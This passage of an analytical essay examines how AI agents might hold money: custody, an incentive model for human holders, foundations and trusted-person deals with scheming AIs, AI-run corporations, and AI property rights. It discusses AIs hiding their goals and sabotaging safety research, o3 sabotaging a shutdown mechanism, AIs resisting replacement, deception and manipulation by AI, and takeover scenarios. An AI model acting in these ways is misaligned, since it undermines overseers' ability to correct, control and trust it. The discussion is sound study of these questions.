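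But the agent would then have a human intermediary again, who could keep everything bought through the account. Anyone the agent harmed might also recover little. If it caused $200,000 of damage and kept $5,000 in the account, the account would cover only 2.5% of the victims' losses. They could also sue the account holder, but according to the essay, an agent might deliberately choose someone with little money.

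### Which kinds of scaling this helps

Software custody makes it easy to add agents. A program can generate a million keys with very little computation, and one set of spending rules can apply to all of them. But ordinary agentic wallets already let one person run many agents without approving their payments, so keeping the keys from that person makes adding agents only slightly easier.

Software-only control does less to increase the sum each agent can safely control. A smart contract can limit losses, so an owner might be willing to put in more money. But nobody can reverse a mistaken payment, and one flaw in a widely used chip could expose every wallet that relies on it. If 10,000 agents each had $1,000 protected by the same model of chip, a single flaw would put $10 million at risk.

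The biggest change is that the agent becomes more independent, mainly from its founder. If the key is secure and she has kept no power over the program or the spending rules, she can't take the money or redirect it. If she also doesn't run the server, she may be unable to stop the agent at all, and its suppliers then hold that power.

Depending on suppliers is different from depending on a single holder. If 20 companies would rent the agent a server, it can survive a refusal by any one of them, as long as it has time to move. Humans also depend on electricity companies and shops without being their property. But a human who is cheated or cut off can go to court, whereas an agent can only try another supplier. The agent would therefore stay independent only while enough suppliers were willing to deal with it, and registration rules like those soniafpearson discusses could greatly reduce their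 number.

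## Economic theory: whether a human intermediary keeps faith with an AI

Most AI agents don't have sole control of the key to a wallet, so they depend on a human holder who could keep the money. The agent can't sue the holder, and often nobody else can either. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, said in an interview with Daniel Filan (*Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*) that if OpenAI's chief executive emptied a wallet belonging to one of the company's models, the law wouldn't forbid it, because by default the coins would be his.

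Lester Telser's *A Theory of Self-enforcing Agreements* (1980) assumes that people keep an agreement no court will enforce only while they expect to lose more by ending it than they would gain by cheating. In 1981, Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler similarly argued that a firm has a reason not to sell shoddy goods if its price includes a premium it would lose once customers found out. By the same reasoning, someone who holds money for an AI needs to be paid enough that continuing the arrangement is worth more to them than taking the money.

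### What honesty has to pay

Suppose a holder looks after a sum *W* for an AI agent. At the end of each year he gets a fee worth *F* more than he could earn elsewhere in the same time. He discounts future money at a rate *r* per year. Each year there is a chance *h* that the arrangement ends for some reason other than theft, such as the developer retiring the model.

Let *V* be what the arrangement is worth to him today if he stays honest. A year from now he will have the fee, and if the arrangement survives, he will still have something worth *V*. Discounting this by one year gives

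*V* = (*F* + (1 − *h*) × *V*) / (1 + *r*),

which simplifies to *V* = *F* / (*r* + *h*). If he takes the money, he gains *W* once and loses all the later fees. He therefore does at least as well by staying honest if

*F* / (*r* + *h*) ≥ *W*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fee is $100,000 a year, the discount rate is 5% and the arrangement has a 15% chance of ending each year. The future fees from staying honest are then worth $100,000 / 0.20, or $500,000. A holder with $400,000 would lose $100,000 by stealing it, while one with $2 million would gain $1.5 million.

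The chance of the arrangement ending matters as much as the discount rate, and it may be high for AI agents because developers often replace their models. If that chance were 45% a year instead of 15%, the ceiling would drop to $200,000.

The formula assumes that the money leaves the holder's hands as soon as the arrangement ends. If he knows in advance when it will end, he has a much stronger reason to steal. Suppose he holds $500,000 and knows that the model will be retired on 31 December. If he steals the money the day before, he loses only one fee of $100,000. An agent that foresaw this might move its money in November, but then the arrangement would end in November and he would have the same reason to steal in October. Telser's theory therefore works only if nobody knows the end date in advance.

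A dishonest holder may also wait before stealing. If he expects the agent's fund to grow from $10,000 to $5 million, it makes sense to look after the $10,000 perfectly and steal the fund once it has grown. Several years of good conduct with a small sum are therefore weak evidence of what he would do with a large one.

### Several holders, and someone who can sue

An agent with $5 million could split it among ten holders, each with $500,000 and a fee of $100,000 a year. None of them would gain by stealing, but the fees would total $1 million a year. Total fees must be at least *r* + *h* of the assets, or 20% a year with these numbers, however many holders there are.

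Few funds could afford to pay holders 20% of their assets every year for long. If the assets earned 5% a year, the fund would shrink by 15% a year and halve in a little over four years. Splitting the money among more holders raises the total that can be safely entrusted to them and limits what any one of them can steal, but it doesn't lower the percentage the fund must pay to keep them honest.

A lawsuit can make it much cheaper. Suppose a third party has the right to sue a dishonest holder and would recover all the money nine times in ten. On average, a thief would keep only a tenth of what he took, so the ceiling rises from $500,000 to $5 million and the necessary fee falls to 2% of assets. If *q* is the chance of recovery, the condition becomes

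*F* / (*r* + *h*) ≥ (1 − *q*) × *W*.

The table shows the most a single holder could be entrusted with without gaining from theft, assuming a fee of $100,000 and a discount rate of 5%.

| Yearly chance that the arrangement ends | Nobody can recover the money | Recovery half the time | Recovery nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| 15% | $500,000 | $1 million | $5 million |
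| 45% | $200,000 | $400,000 | $2 million |

A nine-in-ten chance is probably too optimistic for small sums, since suing costs money. Filan told Salib that someone had stolen his phone in Britain and that he probably wouldn't pursue it, because going there would cost more than the phone. Similarly, nobody would spend $30,000 on lawyers to recover $10,000 for an AI agent. Small funds would therefore have to rely mainly on the fee, which is affordable when there is little to steal.

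### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the holder as a selfish person who acts alone and has nothing to lose except his fee. Real holders often have other reasons to be honest.

Loyalty could matter more than everything in the formula. Some people wouldn't rob an AI agent even if they were sure to get away with it, and Andy Ayrey, who describes himself as Truth Terminal's steward, may be one of them. But a thief who is waiting for the sum to grow behaves just like a loyal holder until it is worth stealing.

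Reputation works like a second fee. If a lawyer who robbed an agent would also lose $100,000 a year of other business, and that business is as risky as the arrangement, her ceiling doubles to $1 million. An anonymous holder has no such business to lose. Salib agreed with Filan that reputation matters a lot in the economy, but thinks it builds on law. He cited *Order Without Law*, law professor Robert Ellickson's book on communities that manage without courts, and said these tend to be small, close-knit groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly. It's also unclear how many of the lawyer's clients would leave, since some might not think that taking money from software was wrong.

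Fear of prosecution adds a fixed amount to the ceiling. If a thief has a 20% chance of a punishment that he would pay $1 million to avoid, the threat is equivalent to an expected loss of $200,000, which raises the ceiling from $500,000 to $700,000. But this works only if taking the money is a crime, which it may well be for a trustee or a company director, but not for someone who already owns the wallet and its contents.

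Shared keys force thieves to cooperate. If five people each have a key and any three can move the money, each of three thieves would get only a third of it, so the ceiling is three times as high, or $1.5 million. Paying all five would cost $500,000 a year, a third of the assets. Shared keys are probably a better bargain than they look on these figures, because a would-be thief has to find two others without approaching someone who reports him, and the three have no enforceable agreement with each other.

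The formula covers only a holder who steals everything at once, so it understates the risk of theft. A more careful thief might overcharge the agent for servers by $2,000 a month and keep collecting his fee for years.

### A foundation with trustees

Some AI safety researchers hope to make deals with AI systems, so they want a reliable way to pay them. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) describes an AI that secretly has different goals from its developer and behaves well mainly to avoid getting caught. It isn't powerful enough to seize control, and it expects a more capable model to replace it soon. The developer might offer to pay it to admit its real goals, point out security flaws or stop sabotaging safety research.

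The proposed deal works like this:

1. The developer donates money to a foundation, earmarked for the interests of that particular AI.
2. The developer trains the AI on documents about the deal, so that it will know about the agreement in later conversations.
3. As the developer verifies that the AI is cooperating, the AI can direct some of the spending, provided it is harmless.
4. Most of the money stays invested until people have better tools for checking whether the AI kept its side.

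The AI might ask the trustees to buy computing power so it could think about what it values, or to give money to a cause it favoured. The main advantage of this arrangement is that the AI would have to trust the foundation rather than the company that can switch it off.

An example in the post can be used to show how an AI's trust in humans affects the size of the promise it needs. If the AI sabotages its developer, it has a 1% chance of controlling the future, a later AI has a 49% chance and humans have a 50% chance. If it cooperates, the human chance rises to 90%, the later AI's falls to 10% and its own falls to zero. Suppose the AI cares only about its own expected share of the future's resources. If it fully trusts the humans to pay, a promise of about 1.1% of those resources makes up for the lost 1% chance, since it gets paid only in the 90% of cases where humans stay in control. If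 it thinks they have only a one-in-ten chance of paying, it needs a promise of about 11%.

Humans could still gain from the more generous deal, since they would have 89% of the resources in 90% of cases instead of 100% in half of cases. But Stastny and colleagues note that a very generous offer might seem less believable.

The trustees might betray the AI, and Stastny and colleagues accept that binding them could be hard because the legal system isn't set up for this. They suggest choosing trustees who care about the mission, and perhaps registering the foundation outside the United States if another country offers better remedies against a disloyal board.

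By the formula above, a foundation protects the AI fairly well against theft. The trustees would have salaries to lose and no right to spend the money on themselves, and someone might be able to sue them. A foundation protects the AI less well against trustees who honestly disagree with it. The deal allows only harmless spending, and a cautious board could decide that almost anything an AI with hidden goals wants might be harmful. A court or government could also overrule a board that was willing to pay.

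The long delay makes these problems worse. If the foundation had a 3% chance each year of failing, changing its mission or losing its money, its chance of avoiding all three for 20 years would be only 54%. An AI could more easily trust a promise of small payments that it can verify straight away, and Stastny and colleagues favour making such payments when an AI can immediately show that its behaviour has improved.

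### Promises through trusted people

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025), a post published a week later, relies less on institutions and more on individuals. Under the proposal, the developer signs a separate contract with each of several people whom the AI trusts. A contract needs obligations on both sides, so each person agrees to publicly recommend that AIs work for the developer. In return, the developer agrees to pay that person if the AI behaves well and would spend the money acceptably. The person then promises the AI that they will spend the payment as it asks.

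If the developer doesn't pay, the trusted person can sue in her own name, so no court has to recognise the AI. She has promised to spend any settlement as the AI asks, but that promise isn't legally enforceable, so the AI now risks betrayal by her instead of by the developer.

For the second promise, the formula gives a ceiling of zero, because the trusted person gets one large payment and no continuing fee (*F* = 0). A purely selfish person would therefore keep any sum. The scheme depends entirely on loyalty and reputation, which explains why the post proposes well-known people such as the philosopher Toby Ord and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. In the comments, its author says that most of the credibility will probably come from particular people's tendency to keep promises, and less from legal or cryptographic mechanisms.

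The AI could also spread its money among several people, preferably in different countries. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of keeping her word. With one person, the AI has a 20% chance of losing everything. With five who decide independently, that chance falls to 0.03%. The AI would still lose 20% of its money on average. People who know each other also may not decide independently.

One commenter pointed out that the AI can't easily check whether the contracts exist, because a developer can fake everything it sees. The author called this a big problem and had no clever solution. An AI that moves freely around the internet would be harder to fool, since forging a video call is harder than forging an e-mail. But such an AI would be harder for people to monitor, and the author thinks safety should come before making the promise believable.

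Another commenter's more basic worry was that the scheme would give a manipulative AI a group of prominent people who felt obliged to it. In reply to a different comment, about when to pay, the author said that AIs shouldn't control large resources until the world is much safer, but that people should be open to keeping some small promises now to set a precedent, such as donating $100 to the Against Malaria Foundation at a model's request. Waiting would limit what a manipulative AI could gain in the meantime, but an AI would have to trust the same people for longer.

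### A corporation that AIs run

In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Salib propose another way to reduce the human's role. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. AIs would run it, but it would have human owners, named in a public registry. A change of owner would take effect only once the registry recorded it.

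The owner would give a master key to an AI manager, which could spend the company's money and settle its lawsuits. The manager could issue weaker credentials to other AIs. One might let its user view a home network's settings but not change them, while another might allow purchases of up to $100. A seller's software would check each credential against the registry in a fraction of a second.

An A-corp would be responsible for everything done with its credentials. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside his job, but an A-corp couldn't argue this about its AIs. Its human owners would normally lose no more than they had put in, though courts could hold them personally liable if, for example, they had used the company to hide a fraud or given it far too little money.

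Arbel and colleagues think businesses would often want to deal with A-corps because A-corps could be sued. They still want the law to eventually require AIs that act in public to register, partly because sometimes the buyer and seller both prefer to stay anonymous. Another reason is that a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car cannot check its credentials beforehand.

An A-corp would give an AI formal authority that it lacks when a human director merely follows its suggestions. But an A-corp is mainly meant to make AIs and their owners identifiable so that the law can hold them accountable, and it is less clear how it would protect an AI from the owner. An owner with the usual powers of a sole shareholder could presumably take the assets lawfully by replacing the manager or closing the company.

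The design also creates a new risk of betrayal between AIs. If a manager shares its master key with another AI that has different goals, that AI can spend everything, and the manager has no legal recourse. Arbel and colleagues answer that managers would have good reason to share keys cautiously, starting with narrow permissions that soon expire, and that companies with careless managers would run out of money and disappear. This may well happen eventually, but the owner and creditors of each failed company would bear losses along the way.

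### Which copy is the owner

All these proposals have to specify which AI the money is for. Suppose a donor leaves $1 million to an AI model, and its developer is running 1,000 copies. If they share the money equally, each has $1,000. If the developer then starts another 9,000 copies, each has $100, even though nobody has stolen anything. The developer could also retrain the model to pursue completely different goals, and it would be unclear whether the original beneficiary still existed.

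A deal may not even bind every copy of the AI. Stastny and colleagues warn that an AI might have a scheming personality in some contexts and a different one in others. By default, the AI also retains no memory of the negotiation after the conversation ends. A developer could put a summary of the deal at the start of later conversations or train the model on documents about it, but the model might still not act as if it had made the promise.

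*How to Count AIs* avoids the philosophical question by having the A-corp own the money. The number of copies then doesn't matter, because a new copy has no money or authority until a manager gives it some. Copying therefore can't create a new claim on the fund.

For example, one copy of a model might have instructions to book a flight to Istanbul, while another has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. The copies are otherwise identical, but they may try to spend the same $800 on different tickets. If the Istanbul copy has the master key, it can let the other copy research taxis to the airport without letting it book anything.

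Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research as evidence that some models care about their copies. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the machine had their only copy. This result fits Arbel and colleagues' interpretation, but a small change in wording can affect a model's behaviour for many reasons, and o3 is now an old model.

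The A-corp is a workable way to settle who may spend the money, but it doesn't establish whose interests a trustee should serve. A foundation's deed would have to define its beneficiary more exactly, perhaps as the version of a model saved on a particular date, together with the conversation in which it agreed to the deal. Stastny and colleagues suggest that the foundation may need to keep both. The trustees could then run that version again and ask what it wanted, though its answer might depend on how they asked.

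### Letting AIs own property themselves

An AI that could own property and sue wouldn't need an intermediary to hold title for it. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans should protect themselves by giving these rights to future AIs. The AIs they have in mind are at least as capable as humans and have different goals from the people who made them.

The argument begins with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI couldn't achieve its goals once replaced, so it would have a reason to resist. Its resistance would give people a stronger reason to shut it down, and each side might conclude that it should strike first.

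Salib and Goldstein argue that a treaty between humans and AIs wouldn't help, because there might be no court left to enforce it after one side had won. They also doubt that a promise never to switch an AI off would be believable, because people might break it as AIs became more capable. Instead, they propose three ordinary legal rights for AIs: to make contracts, hold property and sue over wrongful harm. An AI could then trade a cancer treatment for computing power. Property rights are necessary because a contract is worthless to an AI if someone can take whatever it earns.

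The holder's formula also helps to explain their argument. Suppose trade is worth $10 billion a year to each side and *r* + *h* is 20%. Continued trade is then worth $50 billion to each side, so neither gains by attacking unless it expects to get more than that from a war. If the trade grew each year, peace would be worth even more.

Defenders of this reasoning accept that it has limits. Salib agreed with Filan that the model doesn't apply to an AI that could defeat humanity with little loss to itself. Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that people still might, even if AIs became better at every job. An AI that could earn $1,000 an hour from research would lose money by spending an hour on paperwork that a person would do for $30. But AIs can be copied, and if running another copy cost only $5 an hour, the first AI could leave the paperwork to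 the copy and continue its research. The argument is therefore strongest while computing power is scarce.

Matthew Barnett, in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, adds that rights would give AIs less reason to lie. An AI has good reason to hide its goals if it can own nothing and people may alter it if they discover what it wants. One that wanted paperclips and could own property might earn money and buy them. Barnett also thinks people would lose little from the policy if AIs turned out to share human goals, because the AIs could give their earnings to people. He would combine rights with safety controls.

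One commenter replied that this only moves the line between what an AI may and may not do. An AI that could get more paperclips by owning property could perhaps get still more by secretly starting a pandemic, so it would still have a reason to deceive people. Barnett answered that most AIs of roughly human ability would do better by trading, because theft or violence could lead to their deactivation. His answer seems right about ordinary theft, where the gain is small and the risk of getting caught is high. It is weaker for rare opportunities with an enormous payoff, and a single AI that took one could do great damage.

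Rights would also help an AI against a dishonest holder only if courts enforced them. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests that AIs might not trust human courts to rule against humans, and that legal personality for AIs is probably not achievable within five to ten years. If an AI expected to recover stolen money only one time in ten, the right to sue would raise the holder's ceiling from $500,000 to about $556,000. A human plaintiff with a nine-in-ten chance of recovering the money would protect the AI far better.

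### Whether powerful AIs would respect human property

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, defends these rights without assuming that AIs will want to buy human labour. He thinks property is secure because everyone has an interest in a shared rule protecting it. The other American states could defeat Alaska and take its roughly $1 trillion of wealth, but every other owner would then worry about being next. Assadi expects AIs that own property to reason similarly about robbing humans, even humans who no longer do any useful work.

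He also expects such rights to change what AI companies build. If an AI could keep its wages, the company that trained it would recover its costs only if the AI chose to pay. Companies would therefore have a commercial reason to make AIs that wanted to pay. But they would also have a reason to oppose the rights in the first place, or to train AIs to hand over all their wages without caring about anyone else.

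Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this kind of argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours, just as a farmer can take eggs from his hens without stealing from his neighbours. AIs might also be able to make deals by inspecting each other's minds or jointly building a new AI that both trusted. Humans couldn't safely take part in such deals, they argue, because they couldn't tell a fair proposal from a swindle. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human ownership in a world of far more capable AIs to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. They don't claim to know how the mice would lose it, only that the arrangement wouldn't last.

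They also doubt that there will be many rival AIs, because one might gain a decisive lead or several might merge. Assadi concedes that his argument fails if a single AI can defeat everyone else, but he thinks rapid, self-sustaining improvement in AI software has only a 5–10% chance of happening. He expects AIs to join the economy gradually and inherit its property rules.

Assadi responds to the idea that AIs could inspect each other by saying that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. An AI that two others built together could also contain a hidden flaw that favoured one of them. He points out that Amazon is far better at organising people than someone selling ice cream on a beach, yet doesn't take the seller's ice cream. This comparison is not very reassuring, because a government stronger than Amazon protects the seller. Assadi's historical examples suggest that the danger is greatest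 when a much more powerful society suddenly meets a weaker one outside any shared legal system, as in nineteenth-century Tasmania.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how quickly AIs gain power and how many gain it at once. If many AIs of similar ability spend decades owning shares and signing contracts alongside people, Assadi's account is plausible. If AIs become vastly more capable than humans, the objection seems stronger, since they could just as easily agree on a rule that protects only AIs. Neither outcome much affects whether someone holding $10,000 for an agent today will take the money for themselves.

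### The quantities nobody has measured

Theory is more useful for comparing safeguards than for predicting how many holders will steal. In the illustration, raising the chance of recovery from 90% to 95% doubles the ceiling from $5 million to $10 million, just as doubling the fee would. The two changes have the same effect whatever the true values of *r* and *h* are. Someone designing a foundation might therefore do better to pay for an independent enforcer than to raise the trustees' salaries.

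The actual ceilings are unknown. There seem to be no published figures on how often arrangements to hold money for an AI agent end each year, or on what holders earn from them. The chance of recovery is even harder to estimate, because no court is known to have ruled on a claim that a trustee or other holder stole from an AI. Estimates of how future AIs would respond to property rights come from models and historical comparisons, not from observing AIs that had them.

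Loyalty would be easier to study. A researcher could give each of 200 volunteers a wallet with $50 in it, tell them the money was for an AI agent, and count how many still had it when the agent asked for it a year later. A second group could do the same for a human stranger. The difference would show whether people feel less obliged to an AI, at least when they could gain only $50 by cheating it.
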